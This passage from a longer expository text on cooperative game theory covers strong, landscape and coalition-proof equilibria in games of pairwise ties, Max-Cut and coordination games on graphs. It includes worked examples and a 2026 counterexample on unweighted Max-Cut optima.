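The last of these splits the continent roughly into north and south. Castañeda Dower and colleagues found that this split helps predict how countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly during the Cold War.

#### Ties that differ between options

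The two-option result requires each tie to be worth the same at both options. Otherwise, players who move together can change the value of the tie between them without meeting anyone new. Konishi and colleagues give an example in which two players each privately value option $a$ at 2 and option $b$ at −3, and their tie is worth −2 at $a$ and 4 at $b$.

| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | 0, 0 | 2, −3 |
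| **$b$** | −3, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which choosing $a$ corresponds to defecting, so there is no strong equilibrium.

### Three or more options

Adding a third option can give a coalition a reason to leave a welfare maximiser that was stable with two. In the earlier four-player example, players 1 and 2 could not get together without also joining someone they wanted to avoid. With an empty third option, they can both move there. Each of them then gets 3 instead of 2, while players 3 and 4 each fall from 2 to 0, so $W$ falls from 8 to 6. The coalition's total gain of 2 equals the change in $F$, which is $-1$, plus the value of the new tie between players 1 and 2, which is 3.

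Konishi and colleagues give a larger example in which every tie is either 1 or −1. There are twelve players, five options and no private values. The players form four trios, with ties of 1 between members of the same trio. Each trio has a leader, and the four leaders also have ties of 1 to each other. All other ties are −1.

Welfare is highest when each trio has its own option and the fifth option is empty. Each player gets 2, so $W = 24$ and $F = 12$. But the four leaders can all move to the empty option.

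| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 leaders | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the other 8 players | 2 | 1 |
| $W$ | 24 | 20 |
| $F$ | 12 | 10 |

The leaders started apart and now have six ties to each other. Their total gain is therefore $-2 + 6 = 4$, while the players they leave behind lose 8.

The new profile is itself a strong equilibrium. Followers can raise their payoff from 1 to 2 only by being alone with the other two members of their trio, but their leader would then get 2 instead of 3.

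The leaders cannot all do better by moving elsewhere either. A leader who moves away from the other leaders gets at most 2. If two or more leaders move to the same option, they get at most 3 each from one another. Followers cannot raise the total for these leaders, because each follower adds 1 to the payoff of their own leader but subtracts 1 from that of every other leader. At least one of the leaders who moved therefore gets no more than 3.

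When there are several strong equilibria, small changes in payoffs can determine which has the highest welfare. In another example from Konishi and colleagues, six players can form either two trios or three pairs, and both arrangements are strong equilibria. At first, $F$ is 5.6 for the trios and 6 for the pairs. Reducing each of the three ties within the pairs from 2 to 1.85 lowers $F$ for the pairs to 5.55 without changing how any player ranks the relevant groups. The trios then maximise both $F$ and $W$.

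### Three players with no strong equilibrium

With three or more options, a game may have no strong equilibrium. Konishi and colleagues show this with three players and four options. The table lists the private values, with a dash where the value is so low that the player would never choose that option.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | – | −3.5 | – |
| Player 2 | – | 0 | −0.5 | – |
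| Player 3 | – | – | 0 | −0.5 |

The tie between players 1 and 2 is 3, the tie between 1 and 3 is 1, and the tie between 2 and 3 is −2. In the only Nash equilibrium, they choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ respectively, and each gets 0. Players 1 and 2 can then gain by joining player 3 at $c$, which starts the following cycle.

| Choices of 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs | $F$ | $W$ | Profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
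| $a, b, c$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 move to $c$ |
| $c, c, c$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | −2 | 0 | 3 moves to $d$ |
| $c, c, d$ | −0.5, 2.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 moves to $a$ |
| $a, c, d$ | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 2 moves to $b$ |
| $a, b, d$ | 0, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 moves to $c$ |

The joint deviation brings players 1 and 2 together. It lowers $F$ by 2 but creates an internal tie worth 3, so they gain 1 in total. Four moves by single players then raise $F$ by 0.5 each, returning it to its maximum. Welfare is highest at $(c, c, d)$, which is not even a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 bears the loss from being at $c$ while player 2 gets most of the benefit.

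This kind of failure can occur without private values. Banerjee and colleagues had already shown that a game with symmetric ties and no private values may have no strong equilibrium if there are enough options. In such a game, the welfare-maximising outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, but some coalition can gain by deviating from it.

### When all ties are positive

A strong equilibrium may not exist even if all players like each other. Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, study games in which all private values and ties are non-negative, but players may have different sets of options. The following game is a simplified version of one of their examples. Every tie is worth 2, and each of three players has two available options:

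- Player 1 can choose $x$, with a private value of 1, or $z$, with a private value of 0.
- Player 2 can choose $y$, with a private value of 1, or $x$, with a private value of 0.
- Player 3 can choose $z$, with a private value of 1, or $y$, with a private value of 0.

Each pair of players has one option in common. If players 1 and 2 choose $x$ and player 3 chooses $z$, their payoffs are 3, 2 and 1. Players 2 and 3 can then both move to $y$, which raises player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 and player 3's from 1 to 2. The new pair can be split in the same way, so these moves form an endless cycle. In every profile outside the cycle, some player gains by moving alone. The game therefore has no 2-strong equilibrium, although every profile in the cycle maximises welfare.

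The two-option result doesn't apply because there are three options overall, even though each player can choose only two of them. Players 2 and 3 started on different options and could both move to the third.

If every tie is worth exactly 1 and there are no private values, a welfare maximiser is 2-strong. Payoffs are whole numbers in this case, so a pair that profitably deviates gains at least 2 in total. The value of its only internal tie can rise by at most 1, so $F$ must rise by at least 1, which is impossible at a welfare maximiser. Three players can have three internal ties, which is enough to offset a total gain of 3. *Coordination Games on Graphs* gives a ten-player game of this kind with no 3-strong equilibrium.

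Rahn and Schäfer prove that when ties can have different weights, deciding whether a game has a $k$-strong equilibrium is NP-complete for every fixed $k \ge 2$.

#### How much welfare a strong equilibrium guarantees

If a game with non-negative private values and ties has a strong equilibrium, the welfare of that equilibrium is at least half the maximum. Let $s$ be a strong equilibrium and $s^*$ a welfare maximiser. As in the earlier proof of a similar bound, we can number the players from 1 to $n$ so that each player $k$ would not gain if players $k$ to $n$ all switched from $s$ to their strategies in $s^*$.

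Player $k$'s payoff at $s$ is therefore at least their private value at $s^*$ plus their ties there to players $k + 1$ to $n$. Adding this up over all players counts every private value and every tie at $s^*$ once, so

$$W(s) \ge F(s^*) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} W(s^*).$$

The last step holds because $W$ counts each tie only twice. For coalitions of at most $k$ players, with $k \ge 2$, Rahn and Schäfer prove that every $k$-strong equilibrium has at least a fraction $(k-1)/(2(n-1))$ of the maximum welfare. With $n = 20$ players, this is about 2.6% for $k = 2$ and 50% for $k = 20$.

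#### Deviations that more than double payoffs

A welfare maximiser is stable if coalitions deviate only when every member's payoff more than doubles. Rahn and Schäfer prove that each such deviation raises $W$, so none is possible from an outcome that maximises $W$.

To see why, write the members' original total payoff as $V + X + 2I$, using the earlier notation without the subscripts, and their new total as $V' + X' + 2I'$. The change in welfare is

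$$(V' + 2X' + 2I') - (V + 2X + 2I).$$

The first bracket is at least the new total payoff, which is more than $2V + 2X + 4I$. Welfare therefore rises by more than $V + 2I$, which is never negative.

If the required increase is smaller than a factor of 2, deviations can form a cycle in some games. If it is below the golden ratio, about 1.62, an equilibrium may not exist. In the three-player example, the ties are chosen so that both deviating players gain by the same factor. If a tie is worth $w$, one player's payoff rises from $w$ to $1 + w$ and the other's from 1 to $w$, so the factors are equal when $w$ is the golden ratio.

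### Gradual deviations

In the examples with no strong equilibrium and a fixed value for each tie, players from different options come together at a single one. Le Breton and colleagues rule out such moves. They call a deviation gradual if all members who move to the same option come from the same option:

$$\text{if } i, j \in S \text{ and } t_i = t_j, \text{ then } s_i = s_j.$$

Several groups can move at once, and members who leave the same option can go to different ones. Le Breton and his co-authors justify the restriction by the burden on a bloc of absorbing newcomers from several others at the same time.

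A landscape equilibrium is a profile from which no coalition has a profitable gradual deviation. Every strong equilibrium is a landscape equilibrium. Every landscape equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a move by one player is always gradual. With two options, every deviation is gradual, so landscape and strong equilibria are the same.

Le Breton and colleagues proved that a landscape equilibrium exists when private values are zero, and Konishi and colleagues extended the result to all basic games. In both cases, any profile that maximises $F$ is a landscape equilibrium. To see why, suppose a coalition has a profitable gradual deviation.

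1. If some members move to an option that no other member leaves, consider only the members who move there. They all come from the same option, and their new payoffs don't depend on what the rest of the coalition does. They can therefore profitably deviate without the others.
2. Otherwise, every option that members enter is also one that members leave. Each option receives members from only one other, so the options must match up one to one. All members who leave the same option therefore go to the same place.

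In both cases, the deviation does not change which members are together. Internal ties therefore stay the same, so the deviation raises $F$, which is impossible if $F$ is already at its maximum.

When private values are zero, every welfare maximiser is a landscape equilibrium. In the twelve-player example, the four trios form a landscape equilibrium because the leaders come from four different options and cannot gather at the fifth in a gradual deviation.

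A landscape equilibrium may still be worse for everyone than some other profile. Konishi and colleagues give an example with four players:

- Players 1 and 2 each have a private value of 2.6 for option $a$, and players 3 and 4 have the same value for $b$.
- Everyone has a private value of 0 for option $c$, and no player would choose the remaining option.
- The tie is −1 between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, and 1.5 between all other pairs.

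$F$ is highest when players 1 and 2 choose $a$ and players 3 and 4 choose $b$, which gives each player 1.6. They would get 2 each if they all moved to $c$, but this deviation isn't gradual. It also wouldn't last, because a player who returned alone to their favourite option would get 2.6. The landscape equilibrium is the only Nash equilibrium, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

With no private values, a profile that maximises $F$ also maximises $W$, so it is Pareto efficient. Other landscape equilibria may not be efficient. In another of Konishi and colleagues' examples, six players could form two trios with payoffs of 2, 1 and 1 in each. In the equilibrium, the two players who would get 2 are together and get 1.5 each, while the other four are each alone and get 0. Everyone would gain by forming the trios, but players from different options would have to come together at once.

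#### Ties between players at different options

The full class of additive dyadic games also allows ties between players who choose different options. For example, a firm may benefit when a partner works on a complementary product. Konishi and colleagues prove that these games still have an equilibrium against a narrower set of deviations, in which all members of a coalition move from one option to the same new one, provided that the value of a tie between two players at the same option does not depend on which option it is. Ties within the coalition then keep their value when its members move together, so the members' total gain again equals the change in the potential.

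This result does not extend to members who leave the same option for different ones. In a two-player example, both players choose $a$ at the only Nash equilibrium and get 0 each. If one moves to $b$ and the other to $c$, a tie between those two options gives them 1 each, but either would then gain by returning to $a$.

### Adding an outside option

Players may also be able to stay out. Konishi and colleagues model this as an outside option that gives a payoff of 0 however many others choose it. A tie is then worth nothing when both players stay out, but it counts as usual when they choose the same ordinary option. Two players who leave the outside option together can therefore create an internal tie, even though they started in the same place.

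With a single ordinary option $a$, players have only two choices, but an equilibrium may no longer exist. In a three-player example, the private values for $a$ are −0.5, −2.5 and −2.5. The tie between players 1 and 2 is −1, the tie between 1 and 3 is 2, and the tie between 2 and 3 is 3.

1. If everyone stays out, players 2 and 3 can join together and get 0.5 each.
2. Player 1 can then join as well and get 0.5, which lowers player 2's payoff to −0.5.
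3. Player 2 leaves, which lowers player 3's payoff to −0.5.
4. Player 3 leaves, and player 1, now alone with a payoff of −0.5, leaves too.

Everyone staying out is the only Nash equilibrium, and the move by players 2 and 3 away from it is gradual, so the game has no landscape equilibrium.

In other games, an equilibrium exists but its welfare is much lower than the maximum. Suppose four players have no private values and can either join a single group or stay out. Players 1 and 2 have a tie of 2.1, as do players 3 and 4, and all other ties are −1. Welfare is highest, at 4.2, when one of these pairs joins and the other stays out. But the second pair would then gain by joining, because each of its members would get $2.1 - 2 = 0.1$. Everyone joining is a strong equilibrium, with a total payoff of only 0.4.

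Konishi and colleagues obtain existence results by restricting the signs of the ties:

- If no tie is negative and there are two ordinary options, a strong equilibrium exists.
- If no tie is positive, any profile that maximises $F$ is a landscape equilibrium, whatever the number of options.

The first result does not extend to three ordinary options. In one example, three players all have positive ties, but each pair has only one ordinary option that both are willing to use. Whenever two players are together, one of them can gain by leaving to join the player who stayed out. Each such pairing is a landscape equilibrium, because the new partners come from different places, but none is a strong equilibrium.

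Konishi and colleagues leave open whether games with an outside option, no negative ties and at least three ordinary options always have a landscape equilibrium. They also do not know whether a strong equilibrium always exists when no tie is positive.

They have only a partial answer to the question of which other games they can convert into this form by changing the units of players' payoffs. Two players' ties can be made equal if both players like being together or both dislike it. With three players, this may be impossible even when everyone likes everyone else. Suppose player 1 prefers 2 to 3, player 2 prefers 3 to 1, and player 3 prefers 1 to 2. Symmetric ties would have to satisfy

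$$p_{12} > p_{13} > p_{23} > p_{12},$$

which is a contradiction. The pairing game with no strong equilibrium has the same cycle of preferences.

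## How large a coalition the optimum can withstand on graphs

In a Max-Cut game, each player is a vertex of a graph and chooses one of $m$ colours. Each edge has a positive weight, and a player's payoff is the total weight of their edges to players with other colours. For example, the players could be radio transmitters choosing frequencies, with edges between those close enough to interfere. Most papers call this the Max $k$-Cut game, where $k$ is the number of colours, but here $k$ still means the size of a coalition.

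An edge is in the cut if its ends have different colours, and otherwise it is a conflict. Each edge in the cut adds its weight to the payoff of each of its two players, so $W$ is twice the total weight of the cut. An optimum is a colouring that maximises the total weight of the cut and therefore minimises the total weight of the conflicts.

These are games of pairwise ties in which every tie is negative, because a conflict lowers both players' payoffs by the weight of the edge. There are no private values, so every optimum is a Nash equilibrium. By the earlier identity, a coalition's total gain equals the change in the cut plus the net weight of the conflicts it removes between its own members. Leaving an optimum cannot increase the cut, so a coalition can profit from leaving only if the net weight of those conflicts is at least as large as its total gain.

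With two colours, every optimum is a strong equilibrium by the earlier two-option argument. Gourvès and Monnot proved this for Max-Cut games in 2009, with or without weights.

### Counting the conflicts a coalition can remove

With three or more colours, members who share a colour can leave for different ones, but to gain, each member must move to a colour that another member is leaving. Otherwise that member would do at least as well by moving alone, and no member can gain by moving alone at an optimum.

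This rules out any coalition whose members all start with the same colour. If the members have $c$ colours between them, each has at most $c - 1$ possible destinations, which limits how many conflicts they can remove:

- Among three players, two can share red while the third has green. Both red players then have to move to green, so they still conflict.
- Among four players, two can share red while the others have green and blue. The red players can separate, which removes one conflict.
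- Among eight players, six can share red. If three move to green and three to blue, they remove up to $3 \times 3 = 9$ conflicts.

Going through all the ways to divide a coalition among colours gives the following limits.

| Coalition size | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most conflicts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

### Weighted graphs

Three players cannot remove any conflicts among themselves, so every optimum is 3-strong whatever the weights. Four players can remove only one conflict, but its weight may be large enough to make the whole deviation worthwhile, so an optimum need not be 4-strong. Gourvès and Monnot established both results.

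A small example with three colours shows how four players can gain. Three other players, called anchors, have edges of weight 10 to one another, which keeps their colours different; these colours are called red, green and blue. The table gives the weights of the edges between the four players and the anchors.

| | Red anchor | Green anchor | Blue anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
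| Player 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Player 4 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Players 1 and 2 also share an edge of weight 5, and each has an edge of weight 3 to both player 3 and player 4. The optimum is unique up to renaming the colours, and its conflicts have a total weight of 7. All four players can gain by deviating from it together.

| | Colour before | Conflicts before | Colour after | Conflicts after |
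|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Red | 5 | Green | 4 |
| Player 2 | Red | 5 | Blue | 4 |
| Player 3 | Green | 1 | Red | 0 |
| Player 4 | Blue | 1 | Red | 0 |

Each member gains 1, while the green and blue anchors lose 3 each, so $W$ falls by 2. The new colouring is a strong equilibrium. The game therefore has a strong equilibrium, but not one that maximises welfare.

Nobody has found a general way to prove that weighted games have strong equilibria. The cycles of profitable deviations mentioned earlier rule out a strong potential. Gourvès and Monnot asked whether it would help to consider only minimal coalitions, in which no smaller group could gain by deviating alone. *Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games* shows that it would not, by giving a cycle in which four players deviate together and then four single-player moves restore the original colouring. In 2018 the paper listed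 the existence of strong equilibria as an open problem for both weighted and unweighted graphs.

### Unweighted graphs

If every edge has weight 1, payoffs are whole numbers, so each member of a deviating coalition gains at least 1. A coalition of $k$ players must therefore remove at least $k$ conflicts to deviate from an optimum. According to the table of limits, coalitions of up to seven players cannot remove that many, so every optimum is 7-strong. The argument does not extend to coalitions of eight, because they may be able to remove nine conflicts.

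*Coalition Resilient Outcomes* had examined the possible colour patterns one at a time to prove that every optimum is 5-strong, and had conjectured that every optimum is strong. In *Optimal Colorings of Max k-Cut Game* (2020), Garuglieri, Madeo and colleagues used a count like the one above to prove that every optimum is 7-strong. They published a fuller version as *Optimal Coloring Strategies for the Max k-Cut Game* (2024).

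A deviation can benefit every member of a coalition and still shrink the cut, so a proof for all coalition sizes could not simply show that every profitable deviation enlarges it. In an example from *Coalition Resilient Outcomes*, six players who are all neighbours start with the same colour and move to six different ones. Six other players make room for them by taking the first group's old colour. Each of the 12 players gains 1, but these gains count each of the 15 conflicts removed within the coalition twice, so the cut shrinks by 3. The example did not refute the conjecture, because the starting colouring need not be an optimum.

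Other evidence seemed to support the conjecture. Garuglieri and colleagues compared the optima of random graphs with 15 vertices, and the players whose colours differed between two optima never gained by switching from one to the other. *A Game Theory Proof of Optimal Colorings Resilience to Strong Deviations* (2022) announced a formal proof, but its theorems cover only coalitions whose members all start with the same colour and coalitions whose members have few enough links. The 2024 article describes that result more cautiously, as ruling out "nearly any" profitable coalition.

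#### The 2026 counterexample

In October 2026, Gogoi disproved the conjecture for every number of colours from three up. The counterexample for three colours is a graph with 91 vertices and 2,055 edges, in which 16 players can profitably leave an optimum. Each additional colour adds 25 vertices.

The coalition consists of four groups of four players, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The other 75 players are anchors, in three sets of 25, and each anchor has an edge to every anchor outside its own set. At the optimum, the three sets have colours 1, 2 and 3. The edges within the coalition are as follows, with the members of each group numbered from 1 to 4:

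- Every member of $A$ has an edge to every member of $D$.
- Every member of $A$ and of $D$ has edges to the three members of $B$ with a different number.
- Every member of $C$ has an edge to the member of $A$ with the same number.
- Players 1 and 2 of $C$ have edges to players 1 and 2 of $B$, and players 3 and 4 of $C$ have edges to players 3 and 4 of $B$.

The next table shows how many anchors of each colour a member is linked to, and what happens when the coalition deviates.

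| Group | Links to anchors of colours 1, 2, 3 | Colour before and after | Conflicts per member before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0, 6, 3 | 1, then 3 | 4, then 3 |
| $B$ | 0, 1, 6 | 2, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| $C$ | 6, 0, 1 | 3, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| $D$ | 0, 3, 6 | 1, then 2 | 4, then 3 |

The deviation resembles the four-player one on the weighted graph. The 16 edges between $A$ and $D$ play the role of the heavy edge between players 1 and 2, while $B$ and $C$ allow the two groups to separate. Every member gains 1. The coalition removes exactly 16 internal conflicts, the fewest that a coalition of its size needs to remove. The anchors lose 16 in total, so $W$ stays the same.

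Both colourings have 24 conflicts. Gogoi proves in three steps that no colouring has fewer:

1. In a colouring with fewer than 24 conflicts, each anchor set must contain at least one anchor that has no conflict with other anchors. Three such anchors, one from each set, are all neighbours, so they have different colours. Every other anchor must then have the same colour as the one from its own set.
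2. For each coalition member, one of the three colours is neither their colour before the deviation nor their colour after it. Choosing that colour causes at least six conflicts with anchors, whereas one of the other two always causes at most five. Moving these members to a better colour can only reduce the number of conflicts.
3. Each member now has two possible colours. The proof groups the remaining colourings by how many members of $A$ and how many of $B$ have colour 1. It finds that in each of the 25 cases there are at least 24 conflicts.

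Gogoi developed the counterexample in dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and then checked the mathematics independently.

#### What remains open

Gogoi leaves open whether every unweighted graph has a strong equilibrium and whether at least one optimum is always strong. The 91-vertex graph is not a counterexample to either claim, because the coalition moves to another optimum, which is strong.

After the deviation, members of $B$ and $C$ have no conflicts, so they would never join another deviation. Each member of $A$ and $D$ has three conflicts. At any other colour, they would have at least three conflicts with players who have none now and so would not move away. An anchor would have at least 22 conflicts at any other colour. Therefore no coalition can gain by deviating again.

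The exact size of the largest coalition that every unweighted optimum can withstand is also unclear. Gogoi does not claim that 16 is the smallest coalition that can gain, so the answer is between 7 and 15.

#### Graphs on which the guarantee is larger

The conjecture does hold for unweighted graphs in which no player has more than $2m - 1$ neighbours. Some colour then appears at most once among each player's neighbours, so at an optimum each player has at most one conflict. A coalition of $k$ players has at most $k/2$ internal conflicts, but it would have to remove $k$, so every optimum is strong. With three colours, this covers all unweighted graphs in which players have at most five neighbours.

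Optima also withstand larger coalitions when a graph has no short cycles. *Coalition Resilient Outcomes* proves that if the shortest cycle has length $g$, every optimum is $(2g - 3)$-strong. When $g = 10$, for example, optima withstand coalitions of up to 17 players. A coalition of $k \leq 2g - 3$ players is too small to contain more than two independent cycles, so it has at most $k + 1$ internal edges. To deviate, it would need at least $k$ edges for the conflicts it removes and at least $k/2$ others, because each member must move to a colour that a linked member is leaving.

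An optimum also withstands every coalition whose members are all neighbours of one another, however large. Suppose such a coalition could gain. A member who moved alone to a new colour would conflict with every coalition member already there. The joint deviation must leave that member with fewer conflicts than moving alone would, so the new colour cannot end up with more coalition members than it had before. No colour therefore gains coalition members, and since the coalition's size is fixed, each colour keeps the same number. Because the members are all neighbours, the number of conflicts among them is also unchanged. The coalition's gain would then enlarge the cut, which is impossible at an optimum.

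Gourvès and Monnot proved that, even on weighted graphs, every optimum is a strong equilibrium if the number of colours is at least the number of players minus two.

### Players who want to match their neighbours

*Coordination Games on Graphs* studies the opposite preference. A player's payoff is the number of neighbours with the same colour, and each player can choose only from their own list of colours. For example, people may want to be on the same phone network as their friends, but not every network covers every area. Social welfare is twice the number of edges whose ends have the same colour.

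As shown earlier, every optimum of such a game is 2-strong, so Nash and 2-strong equilibria always exist. Three players may be able to gain by leaving an optimum, however. A coalition of $k$ players can gain this way only if it raises the number of matches among its own members by at least $k$.

#### A game with no 3-strong equilibrium

The counterexample in *Coordination Games on Graphs* has four colours, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and ten players. Six players each choose between two colours, with the pairs $ab$, $bc$, $cd$, $da$, $ac$ and $bd$. Two of these players are neighbours if their pairs share a colour. The other four players each have only one colour and one neighbour. Because of them, $ab$ gets an extra match by choosing $b$, $bc$ by choosing $c$, $cd$ by choosing $d$, and $da$ by choosing $a$.

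Each colour is available to three of the six players, and those three are all neighbours. Any two colours share one player, so only one trio can form at a time. Welfare is highest, at 14, in four profiles. In one of them, the trio forms at $a$, and players $ab$, $bc$ and $bd$ can gain by forming a trio at $b$ instead.

| Player | Choice before | Payoff before | Choice after | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
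| $ab$ | $a$ | 2 | $b$ | 3 |
| $bc$ | $c$ | 1 | $b$ | 2 |
| $bd$ | $d$ | 1 | $b$ | 2 |
| $ac$ | $a$ | 2 | $a$ | 1 |
| $da$ | $a$ | 3 | $a$ | 2 |
| $cd$ | $d$ | 2 | $d$ | 1 |

One of the single-colour players gains a match and another loses one, so $W$ is still 14. The new profile is the old one with every colour moved one step, from $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, $c$ to $d$ and $d$ to $a$. Three players can therefore deviate again in the same way, and four such deviations restore the original profile. From every profile outside this cycle, some coalition of at most three players can also gain, so the game has no 3-strong equilibrium.

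Another example in the same paper, with eight players, has a 4-strong equilibrium but no 5-strong one. The paper leaves open for which other values of $k$ a game can have a $k$-strong equilibrium but no $(k+1)$-strong one.

#### Graphs with few cycles

Any $k$ edges between $k$ players must include a cycle. A coalition that leaves an optimum therefore needs a cycle of members who can all choose the same colour. If the graph has no such cycle, every profitable deviation raises $W$, and every optimum is strong. *Coordination Games on Graphs* calls such a graph a colour forest, and trees are the simplest case.

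If each connected part of the graph has at most one cycle, a profitable deviation cannot lower $W$, but it may leave it unchanged. Suppose three players are all neighbours, and each can choose a common colour or a private one. Each also has one extra neighbour who can choose only that player's private colour. The three players get 1 each if they all choose their private colours and 2 each if they all choose the common colour. Both profiles have three matching edges and are optima, but only the second is strong. On such graphs, an optimum with as many single-colour cycles as possible is always strong.

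Graphs with more cycles can still have larger guarantees than usual. If no two cycles share an edge, a $k$-strong equilibrium exists for every $k$ up to the length of the shortest cycle, which is at least three.

#### Complete graphs

When all players are neighbours, a strong equilibrium always exists, but it may not be an optimum. Players with the same colour then get the same payoff, so *Coordination Games on Graphs* proves this existence result by comparing payoffs from highest to lowest, as in the earlier proof for groups with equal payoffs.

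To see how the optimum can fail, suppose eight players are all neighbours. Four of them can choose $a$ and the other four can choose $b$. Three from the first group and two from the second can also choose $c$.

Welfare is highest when everyone chooses $a$ or $b$, which gives each player 3 and a total of 24. But if the five players who can choose $c$ all do so, they get 4 each, while the player left at $a$ gets 0 and the two left at $b$ get 1 each, so the total falls to 22. The resulting outcome is a strong equilibrium, because none of the five can get more than 4 and the other three cannot change colour.

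Strictly strong equilibria may not exist even on a line of three players. Suppose one end player can choose only colour $a$, the other can choose only colour $b$, and the middle player can choose either. The middle player gets 1 either way, so they can always switch to help the other end player without lowering their own payoff.

#### The difficulty of checking

Checking whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium only requires looking at each player's own options. Checking whether it is $k$-strong can be much harder when $k$ is large. *Coordination Games on Graphs* proves that this problem is co-NP-complete when $k$ is part of the input, so no efficient algorithm solves it in every case unless P = NP.

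The proof shows that a fast test for $k$-strong equilibria would solve the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ vertices that are all neighbours. In the construction, each vertex of the graph can choose either a private colour or a colour common to all. Each of these vertices also gets $k - 2$ new neighbours, which can choose only that vertex's private colour.

If everyone starts with their private colour, each of the original players gets $k - 2$. A player who joins a coalition in switching to the common colour gains only if at least $k - 1$ other members are their neighbours. A coalition of at most $k$ players can therefore gain exactly when it consists of $k$ players who are all neighbours of one another.

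Checking whether a profile is $k$-strong is easier on colour forests. If any coalition of at most $k$ players can gain, so can some connected group of at most $k$ players who all move to the same colour. On a colour forest, the players who can choose a given colour form one or more trees. An algorithm can work through each tree from the leaves towards the root to find the smallest group that can gain. If no such group has $k$ or fewer players, the profile is $k$-strong.

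Repeating the search with $k = n$ leads to a strong equilibrium. Each deviation on a colour forest adds at least one matching edge, so the number of deviations cannot exceed the number of edges.

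## Coalition-proof equilibrium

Coalition-proof equilibrium ignores group deviations that the group's own members would soon abandon. Bernheim and colleagues designed it for situations where players can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments, so an agreement holds only if nobody wants to break it.

### The recursive definition

If the players outside a coalition $S$ keep their actions fixed at a profile $s$, the members of $S$ face a smaller game among themselves, called the reduced game for $S$ at $s$. The definition of coalition-proof equilibrium is recursive in the number of players, starting with one-player games.

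- **One player.** An action is coalition-proof if it gives the player the highest possible payoff.
- **Two players.** A profile is self-enforcing if each player's action is coalition-proof in that player's reduced game, which makes the profile a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile gives both players more.
- **Three players.** A profile is self-enforcing if the actions of each single player and each pair are coalition-proof in their reduced games. Nobody can then gain alone, and no pair can gain by moving to another Nash equilibrium of its reduced game. The profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile gives all three players more.

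The definition extends recursively to $n$ players. A profile is self-enforcing if the actions of every coalition of fewer than $n$ players are coalition-proof in that coalition's reduced game. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for everyone.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, prove that coalition-proofness can be defined equivalently in terms of safe deviations. Any deviation by a single player is safe. A deviation by a larger coalition is safe if no smaller group of its members has a further safe deviation that benefits them all. A profile is coalition-proof if no coalition has a safe deviation that benefits all its members.

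Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because no coalition can profitably deviate from it. In a common-interest game, a welfare-maximising profile is a strong equilibrium, so it is also coalition-proof. No other pure profile is coalition-proof, because all the players could gain by moving together to a maximiser, and no subgroup would then want to leave it. So strong and coalition-proof equilibria are the same in these games.

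Resisting small coalitions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profile to be coalition-proof. In the earlier three-player game with a shared objective of 4 at 000 and 10 at 111, the profile 000 resists every coalition of one or two players, but it is not coalition-proof because all three can gain from a self-enforcing move to 111. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof even though both players would gain by leaving it together.

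### Existence with two players

A two-player game always has a coalition-proof equilibrium if the players can randomise. The proof is the welfare argument with $W$ maximised over the Nash equilibria instead of over all profiles.

1. The set of Nash equilibria is not empty, by Nash's theorem.
2. The set is closed. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so if a sequence of Nash equilibria approaches some profile, no player can gain by deviating alone from that profile either. Probabilities are also bounded, so some Nash equilibrium $x^*$ has the highest $W$ in the set.
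3. If another Nash equilibrium gave both players more than $x^*$, it would have a higher $W$, which is impossible. So $x^*$ is coalition-proof.

The original argument's third premise was that every profitable deviation raises $W$. Here the premise is needed only for profitable deviations by both players to another Nash equilibrium, and these always raise $W$ because there are no other players who could lose.

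The units of payoff do not matter, because the same proof works for any weighted sum of the two payoffs with positive weights. It also works with one player's payoff alone, so each player's favourite Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so it is also the only coalition-proof equilibrium. Its total payoff is 2, while the maximum is 6. The argument therefore guarantees that a stable outcome exists, but not that its welfare is close to the maximum.

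#### Correlated agreements

Moreno and Wooders point out that players who can talk before a game can also coordinate their randomising. In one of their examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm gets 1 if it enters alone and −1 if only its rival enters. Each gets −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of −1/2. This equilibrium is coalition-proof if the firms must randomise independently.

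Now suppose the firms agree to follow a mediator, who privately tells each one whether to enter. With probability 11/16, the mediator tells only one firm to enter, and each firm is equally likely to be chosen. Otherwise, the mediator is equally likely to tell both to enter or both to stay out. Each firm does best by following its instruction, and its expected payoff is −5/16 instead of −1/2. The original equilibrium is therefore not coalition-proof when firms can make correlated agreements.

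With two players, a correlated agreement is coalition-proof exactly when it is a correlated equilibrium and no other correlated equilibrium gives both players more. At least one such agreement always exists, by the same argument as before.

The result depends on when the players can talk. In the game of Chicken, each player can be cautious or daring. If both are cautious, they get 6 each. If only one is daring, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both are daring, they get nothing. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes with positive payoffs, each with probability 1/3, which gives each player 5 on average. The players would do better to agree in advance that the mediator should pick mutual caution with probability 1/2 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 1/4. This is also a correlated equilibrium, and it gives each player 5.25 on average.

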